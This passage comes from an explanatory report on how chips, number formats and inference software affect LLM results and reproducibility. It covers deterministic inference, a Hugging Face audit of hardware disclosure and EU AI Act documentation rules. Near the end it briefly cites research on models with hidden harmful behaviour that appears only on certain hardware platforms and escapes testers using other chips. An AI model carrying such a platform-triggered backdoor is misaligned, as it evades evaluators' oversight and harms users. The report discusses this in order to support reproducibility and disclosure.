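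Fixing the order of addition on one kind of chip doesn't make its results match those of another kind, because the circuits that multiply matrices have their own order of addition, which software can't change. Higher precision works better across chips because it makes the differences too small to matter in most cases, but full 32-bit inference takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the parameters in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits just before each multiplication, which used 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference. In a test with 500 mathematics problems, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups, compared with over 90% in bf16.

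For reinforcement learning, the inference and training programs also have to produce matching results. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports identical results from vLLM and the training program TorchTitan, but each program has its own copy of the model's code, and a slight change to either copy would make the results differ. Jiang's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a way for both programs to share the same calculations.

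*Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic inference and treats variability as valuable in itself. But researchers can have both, because a program can calculate the same probabilities every time and still choose tokens at random. Deterministic software is most useful for testing and training, where it lets developers tell a real change in the model from a rounding difference. A company serving millions of people has less reason to pay for it.

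### What developers disclose

Readers often can't check whether hardware affected a published result. In the June 2026 audit by Hugging Face, Ríos and colleagues searched for signs of training hardware in the description pages, GitHub code and any linked papers of 3,876 of the most downloaded models on the company's site. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models, or 41%, and no sign of any chip for over 40%.

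The audit measures traces of hardware, which do not always amount to disclosure. It counted a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software as strong evidence, but developers also mention CUDA when they explain how to run a finished model, so the true share without disclosed training hardware could be higher. It could also be lower, because the search could miss announcements published elsewhere, some of them only in Chinese, and did not track some smaller chip makers.

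Inference software is also poorly documented. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers from leading conferences in which researchers had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers with no link to code or a project page, only 36% named the inference program. Even among papers with a GitHub repository, over a third did not specify which software versions to install.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some disclosure to officials. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents that state the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The annex doesn't explicitly require them to state the type of chip or the number format. It does require them to describe the infrastructure and tools others need to build the model into their own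 systems, which might cover some inference hardware.

The public has no right to see these documents. Developers must give them to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, and these bodies must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of information, listed in Annex XII, which does not include training compute.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. By the usual formula, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was just under that threshold before any further training. Many models in the Hugging Face audit are far smaller, so the Act will probably do little to fill the gap the audit found.

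### Is it worth documenting the hardware?

In the direct comparison of the H100 and the L40, switching chips changed scores by less than a point, a tiny effect beside that of training compute in the 809-model study. Developers could reasonably argue that the chip matters far less than the data and the training. But they often claim progress based on a fraction of a point, and a small average effect can hide a serious rare one, as happened with the TPU faults in Claude. Pape and colleagues also cite research on models with hidden harmful behaviour that appears only on certain platforms, which a tester using another chip would miss.

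Deterministic software would eliminate much of the variation between runs on the same chip. This weakens the case for disclosing the chip, the program and its settings, but anyone who wanted to reproduce a result would still need to know them. Deterministic software is also too slow for many services, so the version customers use may differ from the one researchers tested.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold hardware details for training than for testing. Competitors who know how many chips are in a cluster and what share came from each supplier can work out how much a company can spend and which suppliers it depends on. A Chinese laboratory that trained on banned chips would also have legal reasons not to disclose them. But naming the GPU, number format and software used to produce a test score reveals very little. Some developers publish much more. DeepSeek, for example,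 disclosed the type and number of GPUs it used to train V3 and how long they ran.

Ríos and colleagues want developers to document both training and inference hardware. The experiments support this more strongly for inference, where readers need the details to interpret a score. The software and number format matter there at least as much as the chip. Knowing which GPU trained a model would rarely help explain its answers, since changing the training GPU seems to have much the same effect as changing the random starting point. That information would be more useful to governments that want to know which countries' chips their AI developers depend on, and they could get it confidentially.
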